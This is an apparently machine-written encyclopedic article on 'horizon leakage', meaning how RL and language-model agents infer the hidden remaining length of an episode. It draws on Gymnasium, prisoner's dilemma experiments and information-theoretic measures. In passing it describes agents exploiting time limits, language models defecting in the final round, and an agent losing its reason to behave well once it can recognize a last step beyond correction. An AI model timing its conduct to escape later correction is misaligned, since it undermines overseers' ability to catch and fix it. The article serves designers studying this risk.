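# Horizon leakage: how agents infer the remaining length of an episode that is hidden from them

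## Episodes, their end, and why designers hide it

Artificial agents, programs that choose a sequence of actions in pursuit of a goal, usually work in runs of limited length, called episodes. An agent that knows when an episode will end may behave differently as the end approaches, so designers sometimes hide the length. Horizon leakage occurs when the agent can still infer the length, exactly or roughly, from the number of steps already taken, the amount of text it has accumulated, the state of the task, or regularities it learned in training. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, and on game theory, which has long studied the effect of a known last round.

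### Steps, rewards and the horizon

An episode is one run of an agent in an environment, from start to final step. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. At each step the agent observes the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come.

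The horizon, T, is the number of steps in the episode. After t elapsed steps, T − t steps remain, and the return from that point is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1) R(T)

Here R(t+1) is the reward for the next step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a fixed T the sum is always finite, so a designer can set γ to 1 and count every reward in full. The horizon matters because the sum stops there, so penalties and benefits that would arrive after step T don't count for the agent.

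The best action can depend on how many steps are left. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an agent with a known lifetime of h steps. It first takes the action that is best with h steps left, then the one that is best with h − 1 left, and so on down to one. In their example with three opening moves, the first move is best with a horizon of 5, because it yields a reward of 6 and the other two yield nothing within five steps. With a horizon of 1,000, the second move is best. They also note that when an agent chooses among gambling machines with unknown odds, the longer the game will last, the more it should explore before settling on one machine.

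A designer need not fix T in advance. The stopping rule may be a probability distribution, in which case each episode has its own realized length, and the useful quantity is the hazard, the probability that the episode ends at this step, given that it has lasted until now:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t) = P(T = t) / P(T ≥ t)

If every episode has ten steps, the hazard is 0 for the first nine steps and 1 at the tenth. If the designer rolls a die after every step and stops at the first six, the hazard is 1/6 at every step. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the discount factor γ can also be read as the probability of living another step, which is 5/6 in the die example.

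### Ends that belong to the task, and cutoffs

An episode can end because the task is complete, as when an agent reaches the exit of a maze or a chess game reaches checkmate. It can also end at a cutoff, which someone imposes from outside the task. A simulated robot could in principle walk forever, but the researcher stops it after 1,000 steps to reset the simulator and give the robot varied experience.

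Gymnasium, a software library that connects learning programs to environments, calls the real end of a task termination and a cutoff truncation. Older versions sent the learning program one signal, "done", for both. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the maintainers split it. Many learning methods estimate the value of a step as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. That second term should be zero when the task is over, but using zero after a cutoff makes the estimate wrong, because more reward would have followed. The mistake was common. Of the top four tutorials that a web search returned for one standard algorithm in July 2022, only one handled the distinction correctly.

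A time limit can be either a termination condition or a cutoff. If the task itself is to do as well as possible in 60 seconds, the limit is one of its rules, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts running out of time as termination. The agent's observations must then include the remaining time, because otherwise two situations that call for different actions would look identical. For a cutoff, the Foundation advises leaving the limit out of the observations and says the agent therefore "has no idea" about it. Horizon leakage casts doubt on that conclusion, because an agent may be able to infer the remaining time even when its observations don't include it.

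Agents built on language models have the same parts in a different form. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The harness is the program around the model. It calls the model, runs whatever command the model has written (such as a search or a code test), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Each such cycle is a step. When the text nearly fills the context window, some harnesses replace the earlier history with a summary so that work can continue, which engineers call compaction. An episode may end because the model signals that the task is finished or because the harness has reached its maximum number of steps, tokens or minutes. The second kind of ending is a cutoff, like the robot's.

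### Behavior near a known end

An endgame effect is a change in behavior that occurs because the end is near, or because the agent believes that it is. The classic demonstration comes from *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), in which 35 first-year economics and business students played 25 matches of ten rounds each, changing opponents after every match. In each round, both players chose either a high price (cooperation) or a low price (defection). If both chose high, each earned 60 pfennigs, and if both chose low, each earned 10. If their choices differed, the player with the low price earned 145 and the other lost 50.

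Everyone knew that the tenth round was the last, and perfectly rational players with that knowledge would never cooperate. In round ten, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has no later round in which to retaliate. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in round nine will change round ten, and defection is the better choice in round nine as well. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

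The students instead learned to cooperate first and only later discovered the advantage of stopping just before the end. Selten and Stoecker looked for matches in which both players cooperated for at least four rounds in a row, at least one of them then defected, and neither cooperated again. Only 5 of the 18 pairs played this way in the fifth match, but all 18 did in matches 21 to 24. Between match 13 and match 25, the average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 to 7.4, though groups differed a good deal (by the last match one group averaged 5.5 and another 9.0). Three students never intended to defect, as a matter of principle.

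Selten and Stoecker argue that the players who defected did not cooperate earlier because they valued cooperation for its own sake, since they gave it up when defecting earned them more money. They explain the players' behavior with a simple learning model. A student whose opponent defected first will, with some probability, plan to defect one round sooner in the next match. A student who defected before the opponent may plan to defect one round later.

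Not every later experiment reproduced the forward creep, and in some the first defection came later as players gained experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, ran a new one, and found two processes that pull in opposite directions. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice they adopt a threshold, cooperating up to a chosen round and defecting from then on, and this removes many stray early defections. Once players have thresholds, however, the best reply to an opponent who will defect in round m is to defect in round m − 1, and the thresholds drift toward the start. The drift can be very slow. In the new experiment's most favorable condition, with eight rounds and a modest gain from defection, about 90 percent of players still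 cooperated in the first round after some thirty matches. So a known end reliably changes late behavior, while the full collapse that backward induction predicts may never arrive in practice. (Some language models also cooperate through round nine of ten and then defect, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).)

The same kind of effect appears in a newly initialized learning program once the remaining time is among its inputs, even though the program, unlike students in a laboratory, has no experience of deadlines. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) isolate the effect in a toy task they call the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward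 of −1. The episode ends after T steps.

Suppose that T is 10. A jump at step 10 earns 1, because the episode ends before any penalty applies. A jump at step 9 earns 1 and then loses 1, for a total of 0, and a jump at step 1 gives a total of −8. An agent that receives the remaining time can learn to stay put for nine steps and jump at the tenth, but an agent that cannot tell one step from another does best never to jump. The timing must be exact, since an agent that jumps one step early or waits one step too long gets 0, the same as an agent that never jumps.

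The time remaining can also affect how much risk an agent should take. In the same paper's Queue of Cars task, the agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from an exit, and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with a probability of 50 percent. Overtaking does so with a probability of 80 percent but carries a 10 percent risk of a collision, which ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, and that in the remaining 10 percent of cases an attempt to overtake leaves it where it was. With one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent for staying in the queue. With two steps left, it is better to wait once and overtake only if the car hasn't moved, which succeeds 90 percent of the time, against 88 percent for overtaking at once. Pardo and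 colleagues found that an agent with access to the remaining time learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance left. Agents without it settled on a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and the mixture varied between training runs.

Pardo and colleagues give the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to travel forward. In episodes of 300 steps, an agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to hop efficiently and then to dive forward just before the limit to gain a little extra distance. They call this a "photo finish". The robot would crash if the simulation continued, but the episode ends first. An agent trained with the same algorithm but without the time input did not learn to dive.

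### Why and how designers hide the end

Whether the dive is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. If the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, the dive is correct. Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent the time in such cases, which improved performance on several standard control tasks. If the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping and used the 300 steps only to organize training, the agent has learned to exploit a limit that isn't part of the task, and it will fall over in use.

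Designers hide the end of an episode because an agent that cannot tell when the end will come cannot time its behavior to it. In the Last Moment problem, this removes the jump. In repeated games, it removes the round from which backward induction starts. Selten and Stoecker note that games of unknown length resemble infinite ones, in which cooperation can be a stable outcome among self-interested players. The same reasoning applies to an agent that behaves well because it may be corrected later in the run, since it loses that reason at a final step it can recognize.

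Designers usually hide the end of an episode in one of three ways. The simplest is to leave some or all of the time information out of what the agent observes. Gymnasium does this by default, so a researcher who wants the agent to see the time has to add it. The language models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) played 15-round repeated games against each other, and the prompt showed the current round number but gave no hint of the total.

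Designers can also randomize the length. The political scientist Robert Axelrod did so in the 1980s for his second tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, played by computer programs that people had submitted. In his first tournament, all matches had the same fixed length. For the second, he announced a probability of 0.00346 that a match would end after any given move, which implies a median of 200 moves (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). In practice, he drew five lengths beforehand, from 63 to 308 moves, and used the same five for every pair of programs. Each program received the current turn number as an input, but not the length of the match.

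The remaining option is to train the agent as if episodes had no end. Episodes still stop at a cutoff, but the learning update treats the cutoff as an interruption and includes an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Pardo and colleagues call this technique partial-episode bootstrapping.

All of these control only what the designer gives the agent, which still has its own record of the episode so far and whatever it learned from earlier episodes. Pardo and colleagues observe that if the limit never varies, the elapsed time is as good as the remaining time, and that an agent could measure the elapsed time from the start of the episode. This leaves open how much an agent can infer about the remaining time, T − t, when it hasn't been told T.

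## What counts as a leak of the horizon

A cue, such as a round number in the prompt, leaks the horizon if it changes what an agent is justified in believing about the number of remaining steps. The test compares two agents that differ only in the cue. If a perfect reasoner's probabilities for the number of remaining steps would be the same in both positions, the cue has not leaked the horizon.

### Measuring the change in belief

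Let R be the number of remaining steps, C the cue, and B everything else that the agent observes or has learned. The size of the leak is then the mutual information between R and C, given B:

I(R; C | B) = H(R | B) − H(R | B, C)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely lengths has three bits. The formula takes the average uncertainty about the remaining steps without the cue and subtracts the average uncertainty with it.

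Suppose a designer tosses a fair coin before each episode and sets the length to 10 or 20 steps. An agent that knows this rule starts with one bit of uncertainty about the length. If the task description contains the word "quick" in every short episode and in no long one, the word leaks the whole bit. If it appears in three quarters of the short episodes and one quarter of the long ones, it leaks only about 0.19 bits, because its presence or absence moves the agent only from even odds to three to one.

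How much a cue adds depends on what the agent already knows. If episodes always last 200 steps, an agent that knows the length but has lost count could be at any step, which is 7.6 bits of uncertainty. The step count removes all of it, so a token count would then add nothing. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the same kind of comparison to measure what a model's internal representation adds to a baseline. It scores a predictor that receives both, scores it again with the representation replaced by zeros, and takes the difference.

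The result also depends on where the probabilities in the formula come from. If they come from the designer's stopping rule, the formula measures how much an agent that knew the rule could learn from the cue. An agent that doesn't know the rule has to spread its belief over many possible rules, and may learn much less from the same cue. For example, when a round counter shows 12, an agent that knows games last 15 rounds can work out how many remain, while an agent that doesn't know this learns only that the game lasts at least 12 rounds.

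### Four things an agent may know

"The agent knows when the episode ends" can mean several things. The agent may know the stopping rule, for example that a die roll after every step determines whether the episode ends. It may know the number of steps elapsed, t, or the realized length, T, of the episode it is in. Or it may believe, rightly or wrongly, that the episode has some limit.

An agent can know the stopping rule, the number of steps taken so far, or the realized length of the episode without knowing all three. The entrants in Axelrod's second tournament had the stopping rule and the turn number but not the realized lengths. An agent with the rule and the count can work out the hazard, which is the chance that the episode ends at the next step given that it has lasted this long. An agent that knows the realized length but not the count can't tell how many steps remain. This could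 happen after compaction, if the summary of the agent's history omits the number of steps it has taken.

Late changes in behavior are weak evidence of a leak on their own, because an agent's belief about the limit can produce an endgame effect even when nothing has leaked. For example, an agent that wrongly expects step 50 to be the last may change its behavior at step 49. Conversely, an agent that knows exactly when the episode will end may ignore that information.

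### Imposed limits and the agent's own finish

An agent may also be able to predict when it will stop of its own accord. This is not horizon leakage in the sense that matters to a designer who has hidden a cutoff. Let F be the step at which the agent would finish the task and L the limit that the harness imposes. The episode ends at whichever comes first:

T = min(F, L)

A language model asked to count down from 40 can reasonably predict F, because the request fixes the length of the answer. But the request gives no information about L, the only thing the designer hid.

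In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are linear functions that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations, to estimate how many tokens of an answer remained. The probes did better than a constant guess. But the researchers excluded every answer that reached the maximum length, because such an answer has no observed natural end to compare with the prediction. Their result therefore concerns F, and a probe could predict F perfectly even if the model had no information about L. A test for leakage of the cutoff needs to include episodes in which the cutoff takes effect and vary L while keeping the task the same.

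The same imposed time limit can look different to agents that behave differently. Pardo and colleagues point out that, to an agent without time information, a fixed limit of T steps looks like a random chance of ending in whatever state the agent occupies. If the agent stays in the starting state for the whole episode, that chance is 1/T per step. If it always moves away at once, episodes longer than one step never end in that state, and the chance appears to be zero. The states an agent visits can thus become cues about the limit, and its policy helps determine which ones do.

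### What a leak is worth

Mutual information measures how much an agent could know. A designer usually cares more about what the agent could do with that knowledge, and a suitable measure is the extra return that the agent can earn by using the cue:

W(C) = (best expected return with C) − (best expected return without C)

W is never negative for a perfect reasoner, because the reasoner can always ignore the cue. Research on computer security uses an equivalent measure. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) measures the leakage of a secret, such as a password, by how much an adversary's best expected gain from exploiting it rises after observing the system's output. For horizon leakage, the secret is the number of remaining steps and the gain is the return. The security framework also allows a ratio instead of a difference, but the ratio is undefined when the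 agent can earn nothing without the cue.

In the Last Moment problem, a jump gives a reward of 1 and every step after it gives a reward of -1. Time information raises the best return from 0 to 1.

Now suppose the designer replaces the fixed length with a constant hazard, h. After a jump, the episode ends at once with probability h, and it goes on for exactly k more steps with probability (1 − h)^k h. The expected number of further steps, and so the expected cost of the jump, is

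0 · h + 1 · (1 − h)h + 2 · (1 − h)²h + … = (1 − h)/h

If the episode ends with probability h at each step, the jump has an expected return of 1 − (1 − h)/h, or 2 − 1/h, which is positive only if h is above one half. If a die roll ends the episode with probability 1/6 at each step, the agent can expect five penalties and loses 4 on average. If h is 0.8, it gains 0.75 on average.

When the hazard is below one half, the agent can do no better than stay where it is, even if it knows both the rule and the step count. A leak of the realized length would then be worth the full 1, because the agent could time its jump exactly. At a hazard of 0.8, the same leak would be worth only 0.25, because an agent without it can already earn 0.75 by jumping immediately.

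A cue can also be very informative without increasing the agent's expected return. Suppose a signal in the die example raises the probability that the current step is the last from 1/6 to 1/2 but doesn't affect the probabilities for later steps. If the episode continues after a jump, the agent can expect six penalties, so the expected return from jumping is 1 − (1/2 × 6) = −2. Jumping has a positive expected return only when the probability of an immediate end exceeds 5/6, or 1 − h in general.

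In some tasks, knowing the exact remaining time doesn't help the agent. In a grid task from Pardo and colleagues, the agent starts in a random cell and has three steps to reach either a goal that gives 50 points or one that gives 20, losing 1 point per move. The best policy doesn't need the remaining time, because the starting cell already determines whether a goal is within reach.

Averages can hide a rare but complete leak. If a faulty harness prints a warning before the last step in one episode out of a thousand, and the agent would otherwise never jump, the warning is worth 0.001 per episode on average in the Last Moment problem, but 1 in the episode where it appears. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) defines leakage separately for the expected case and the worst case. A designer who worries about a single harmful action at the end should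 look at the worst case.

### Cases that strain the definition

A cue can be precise and wrong. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that the new Anthropic model, when used in Cognition's coding agent, consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. It was "very precise about these wrong estimates" and sometimes wrapped up tasks early.

Whether a wrong number leaks anything depends on the error. If a displayed count is always 20 percent too low, it still determines the true count. Measured by mutual information, this is a complete leak, because a perfect reasoner could correct the error. If the number has no relation to the true limit, the mutual information is zero. An agent that believes the number can lose points in either case. In a ten-step Last Moment episode, an agent convinced that step 8 is the last will jump there and finish with −1, but it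 would have finished with 0 if it had ignored the number.

This loss can show up when information is measured for one agent in one episode. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses such a pointwise measure, which compares a model's probability for the true answer with and without some input. The value is negative when the model would have done better to ignore the input. For example, if a misleading limit lowers an agent's probability for the true length from 1/8 to 1/64, the value is −3 bits.

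An agent may also have a cue that it cannot use. Suppose the harness writes the step limit into a log file in encoded form, and the agent can open the file but not decode it. The mutual information between the file and the limit is high, but reading the file doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the limit. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) handles such cases by counting only the reduction in uncertainty that a given class of predictors can achieve. This usable information equals mutual information when the predictors are unrestricted. When they are restricted, processing such as decryption can increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information.

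The encoded limit has leaked in the sense that it is present in what the agent can observe, but this agent can't use it. The same file may be very useful to a stronger model, or to the same model with a tool for running code, so a designer who finds no effect in a weak model has learned little about the next model.

The last case is an agent that changes its behavior at step 200 out of habit, with no belief about the end. Training could produce this habit if every training episode stopped at step 200 and a particular move was rewarded there. The training limit has leaked even without a belief, because the definition requires only that a perfect reasoner could infer something from what the agent observes or has learned. Here, the learned policy contains information about the limit because it switches at step 200.

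The step count may trigger the switch regardless of whether the end is near, in which case the switch is not an endgame effect. A longer episode can help to show whether this is so. An agent that learned the Last Moment problem in ten-step episodes, with the elapsed steps as its input, would jump at step 10 of a 20-step episode if it kept its habit, and finish with −9. An agent that received the remaining steps and had learned to respond to them would wait until step 20. In ten-step episodes, the two agents would behave the same way.

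### A hidden horizon of fifteen rounds

Distinguishing a stopping rule from a step count changed the interpretation of a published experiment. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), seven language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could exchange messages before each round. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 points and the other player got none.

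In this first version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the length as random, between 7 and 15 rounds with equal probability, and stated that the players knew the maximum. Under that description, the round number would have leaked a lot, since the chance that the current round was the last would have risen from 1/9 in round 7 to 1 in round 15. The known maximum would also have given backward induction a starting point, so perfectly rational players would have defected throughout. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore interpreted a cooperation rate of about 70 percent as a departure from rational play.

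According to the corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, the program actually ran every game for exactly 15 rounds. The prompt gave the models the round number, and therefore the elapsed steps, but not the stopping rule, the realized length or an upper bound. A model in round 12 might have guessed that the end was close, perhaps because many experiments are short, but nothing in the prompt would have supported that believed limit.

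The correction also raised the cooperation rates. The program had recorded every empty answer as a defection. One model, Kimi K2 Thinking, gave empty answers 78 percent of the time because it used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning, so its cooperation appeared to fall from 77 to 5 percent. Across all models, the recorded rate fell from 0.90 in the first two rounds to 0.76 in the last five. Without the empty answers, it fell from 0.945 to 0.895, and every block of rounds was between 0.89 and 0.95.

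Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew universal defection as the benchmark. The players didn't know which round was last, so they couldn't reason backward from it, and high cooperation no longer contradicts the theory. High cooperation also isn't evidence that the models resisted a temptation to defect at the end, because the prompt gave them no way to recognize the end.

A small endgame effect is still possible. The corrected figures group rounds 11 to 15 together, and if all the defections in that block fell in round 15, they would make up about half of that round's moves. The first version mentioned spikes of late defection, strongest in Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answers in this game were all valid. If those spikes are real, the round number alone cannot explain their timing. A guess about the usual length of such games or a habit from training would better explain it.

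The sources of leakage differ in what else an agent needs before it can estimate the remaining steps:

| Source | Example | What the agent also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | A round number in the prompt | The stopping rule |
| Context window or token budget | A window that is nine-tenths full | The size of the window or budget, and what the harness does when it runs out |
| Task progress | Two files left to check out of thirty | A link between the size of the task and the limit |
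| Changes in the environment | A service that shuts down shortly before the end | Experience of what usually follows the change |
| Training | Training episodes that always ended at step 200 | A way to track elapsed steps, and a similar limit in use |

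## What the step count reveals under different stopping rules

An agent that knows the stopping rule and counts its steps without error may learn the number of remaining steps exactly, roughly or not at all, depending on the rule. Real agents may not count this accurately. In the calculations below, the agent is at step t and doesn't yet know whether the episode will continue. "Further steps" are the steps after step t.

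### Hazard and expected further steps

If every episode lasts 100 steps, the hazard is 0 through step 99 and 1 at step 100. At step t, the agent can therefore calculate that exactly 100 − t steps remain.

Now suppose the designer draws the length uniformly from 1 to 100. At step t, the lengths t, t + 1 and so on up to 100 are still possible. There are 101 − t of them, all equally likely, and only one ends the episode now:

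h(t) = 1/(101 − t)

The hazard rises from 1% at step 1 to 10% at step 91 and 100% at step 100. At step t, the number of further steps is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 − t, so its average, (100 − t)/2, falls from 49.5 at step 1 to 4.5 at step 91. An agent that counts steps can therefore estimate the remaining length only roughly at the beginning of the episode, but much more precisely near the end.

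With a constant hazard h of 1%, the expected number of further steps is (1 − h)/h, or 99, at every step. An agent that has survived 500 steps should expect as many more as one that has just started.

The step count carries no information about the remaining length if and only if the hazard is constant. If the count carries no information, the distribution of further steps is the same at every t. The probability of zero further steps, which is the hazard, is then also the same at every t. Conversely, if the hazard is a constant h, the probability of exactly k further steps is (1 − h)^k h, which doesn't depend on t.

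The price of a constant hazard is that episodes have no maximum length. At 1%, about 5 percent of episodes last longer than 300 steps, and about one in 23,000 lasts longer than 1,000. Most designers would add a cap, and the cap makes the count informative again. With a hazard of 1% and a cap at 300 steps, the expected number of further steps is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(300−t) = 99 × (1 − 0.99^(300−t))

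Suppose an episode has a 1% chance of ending after each step and a hard cap of 300 steps. The expected number of steps remaining is about 94 at step 1, 63 at step 200 and 9.5 at step 290, although the chance of ending is 1% at all three. An agent therefore has to consider the cap, as well as the chance of ending now, to infer that the end is approaching.

### What the count is worth in the Last Moment problem

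In the Last Moment problem of Pardo and colleagues, a single jump earns 1 and every step after it costs 1. Without the count, the best return is 0 under all of these rules, so the value of the count is the best expected return that an agent can get with it. A plan to jump at step s, if the episode lasts that long, has the expected return

P(T ≥ s) × (1 − expected further steps at s)

With a known length of 100, the agent jumps at the last step and pays no penalty, so the count is worth 1.

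Under the uniform rule, only one episode in 100 lasts until step 100. A jump there earns 1, so the expected return is 0.01. Two episodes in 100 reach step 99, and half of those have one more step, which adds a penalty of 1. Jumping at step 99 therefore has an expected return of 0.02 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.01. At step 98 the expected penalty is 1, which cancels the reward, and at earlier steps the penalty is larger than the reward, so knowing the step count adds at most 0.01 to the agent's expected return.

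With a constant hazard of 1%, a jump at any step has an expected return of 1 − 99 = −98, so the agent never jumps, and knowing the step count adds nothing to its return.

With a cap of 300 steps, a jump is safe only at step 300. The probability of reaching that step is 0.99^299, or about 0.05, which is also the value of the step count. Jumping at step 299 earns 0.01 on average, so it is better to wait for the chance to earn 1 at the next step. With a cap of 1,000 steps, both the probability and the value fall to 0.99^999, or about 0.00004.

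| Stopping rule | Hazard at steps 1 and 91 | Expected further steps at steps 1 and 91 | Value of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 steps | 0 and 0 | 99 and 9 | 1 |
| Uniform from 1 to 100 | 1% and 10% | 49.5 and 4.5 | 0.01 |
| Constant 1% | 1% and 1% | 99 and 99 | 0 |
| Constant 1%, capped at 300 | 1% and 1% | 94.1 and 86.9 | 0.05 |
| Constant 1%, capped at 1,000 | 1% and 1% | 99.0 and 99.0 | 0.00004 |

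The agent benefits when it can recognize a step as the last. About 5 percent of capped episodes end at step 300, compared with 1 percent of uniform episodes at step 100, so the cap benefits the agent five times as much as the uniform rule, even though the hazard rises more visibly under the uniform rule.

Raising the cap makes the loss rarer but no smaller. In a million episodes with the cap at 1,000, about 44 would reach the final step, and in each of them the agent could identify that step as the last. That may be acceptable if the worst final action reduces the reward by a point, and unacceptable if it does serious harm.

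### When the agent doesn't know the hazard

When the hazard is constant, the step count is uninformative only to an agent that knows the hazard rate. Suppose the hazard is 10% in half of all episodes and 1% in the other half, and the agent isn't told which kind it is in. At the first step, it estimates the hazard as the average, 5.5%.

Each step that the episode survives is evidence for the lower hazard. The probability of surviving 20 steps is 0.9^20, or about 0.122, at the higher hazard and 0.99^20, or about 0.818, at the lower one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hazard is 10% falls from one half to

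0.122 / (0.122 + 0.818) ≈ 0.13

The new estimate of the hazard is 0.13 × 10% + 0.87 × 1%, or about 2.2%. After 50 steps it is about 1.1%.

Under this rule, a high step count means that the end is probably far away, whereas under the uniform rule it means that the end is near. The expected number of further steps rises from 54 at the start to about 87 after 20 steps. This information doesn't help the agent in the Last Moment problem, because jumping is already a bad bet at the start and gets worse later. It could matter a lot in a task where the agent must decide whether a slow investment will have time to produce a return.

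The same applies if a designer keeps one constant hazard but doesn't disclose it. An agent that starts out unsure whether the hazard is 10% or 1% will still update on the step count, even if the hazard is 1% in every episode. So a designer who wants the count to be useless has a reason to disclose the hazard, or at least has nothing to gain by hiding it from an agent that can estimate it over many episodes.

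### Why two players differ from one

A distant step cap matters very little to a single agent, but in theory it can change the behavior of two self-interested agents from the first step if they respond to each other.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one decision-maker if the opponent is a known program. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) used a program that plays Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the human player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Mutual cooperation gives the player 75 points a round and mutual defection 30. A player who defects against a cooperating program gets 120, and one who cooperates against a defecting program gets 15.

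Let δ be the probability that the game continues after each round, which is one minus the hazard. A player who always cooperates can expect 75/(1 − δ) points, and one who defects from the start can expect 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 0.5, so the player should cooperate if the game is more likely to continue than to end. Because δ is constant, this is true in every round.

With a 1% hazard and a cap at round 1,000, a player who reaches round 1,000 should defect there, since no punishment can follow. It should still cooperate in round 999. Cooperating there and defecting in round 1,000, if the game gets that far, yields 75 + 0.99 × 120 = 193.8 points on average, while defecting in round 999 yields 120 + 0.99 × 30 = 149.7. The cap therefore changes the best move only in round 1,000. Defecting there gains 45 points, but only about one game in 23,000 lasts that long, so the average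 gain is about 0.002 points per game in an expected total of about 7,500.

If a second player with the same aims replaces the program, and the cap is common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), backward induction from round 1,000 leads both players to defect in every round. The argument does not depend on the probability of reaching round 1,000, so a cap that takes effect once in 23,000 games has the same theoretical consequence as a fixed length of ten rounds.

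This unraveling depends on the cap being common knowledge, and making each player somewhat unsure what the other knows is enough to prevent it. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models two partners who each know the period in which they will leave. The partnership ends when either one leaves. In each period, a partner can shirk or work. Working lowers their own payoff by P and raises the other partner's by a larger amount, R.

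A partner in its last period always shirks. In the period before that, it expects the other partner to leave later and to reward work with more work, so working can still be worthwhile. If the exits are independent and each partner leaves with a constant hazard of 1 − δ, the partnership lasts another period with probability δ², and cooperation until the last period is an equilibrium whenever δ² is at least P/R. If work lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, that probability must be at least one in three. The same condition would apply if neither partner knew when it would leave.

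Cooperation is harder when the exits are correlated. Salmi lets the exits coincide with probability α. In the same example, if α is at least one half, the simple strategy of working until one's last period no longer holds up, because a partner about to leave has too much reason to think the other is leaving too. More elaborate strategies, in which partners start shirking at random as their exits approach, still support long cooperation for almost any α below 1. At α = 1, the end is common knowledge and cooperation collapses.

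Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012) created a similar situation in *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* by giving two players different information about the same game. One player's signal was the true number of rounds, R, and the other's was R − 5. A player with the signal 20 knew that the game would last either 20 or 25 rounds. If it was 25, the opponent had the signal 25 and would consider 30 rounds possible. In a 30-round game, that opponent would be facing a player with the signal 30, who would consider 35 possible. Each player knew that the game was finite and that the other knew this too, but no round was commonly known to be an upper limit.

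Many players cooperated beyond the round given by their own signal. A player with the signal 20 who was still playing in round 21 knew that round 25 would be the last. The opponent didn't know this and could still be induced to cooperate. So a player can know when the game will end and still keep cooperating for a time, though the result doesn't establish whether such players wanted to keep the opponent cooperating or were simply willing to cooperate.

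### Can a stopping probability stay constant?

Since a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, economists have used random endings to approximate games without a last round. Fréchette and Yuksel (2025), in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, call random termination the standard method. The method is appealing partly because a constant continuation probability plays the role of the discount factor in the theory of infinite games. It also resembles ordinary life, where people often don't know when a relationship will end.

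In *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players* (1997), Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich object that no laboratory can keep the stopping probability constant. A session has a maximum duration, so the probability "must become one eventually". Sensible subjects know that the session will end by evening, even though the instructions may describe a constant probability. Selten and colleagues preferred games of known finite length, which earlier experiments had suggested would produce similar behavior except in the last few rounds.

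The objection is logically correct, and it also applies to artificial agents, since no one runs an episode forever. For a subject facing the Grim program, though, the cap is negligible, because even at a continuation probability of 0.85, the highest that Duffy and colleagues used, fewer than one game in ten million would last more than 100 rounds. The objection has more force when two players face each other, because backward induction applies however unlikely the game is to reach the cap.

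Yet subjects may disagree about when the experimenter would step in. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) mentions this variation in beliefs as part of the case against random endings. Salmi's model suggests that the variation could instead count in favor of random endings, because backward induction needs a last round on which both players agree, and a vague sense that the session must end sometime doesn't supply one.

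Experiments have not settled whether the two kinds of ending are interchangeable. Bigoni and colleagues report that Dal Bó, in 2005, compared short games with fixed and random endings and found significantly less cooperation under the fixed ending, in the first round as well as the last. Normann and Wallace, in 2012, found no significant difference when the endings followed 22 rounds that all groups played in the same way. (Some designs begin with a fixed number of rounds and start random termination only afterwards. In another, block random termination, players learn only at the end of a block of rounds whether the game has already ended.)

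The ending can also be left unspecified. In a later experiment, Bruttel and co-authors let players choose not to learn the length of a finite game. Pairs who didn't know the length avoided the usual drop in cooperation near the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle, especially if the players didn't know that their partner had also wanted to remain ignorant.

### People who guess the last round

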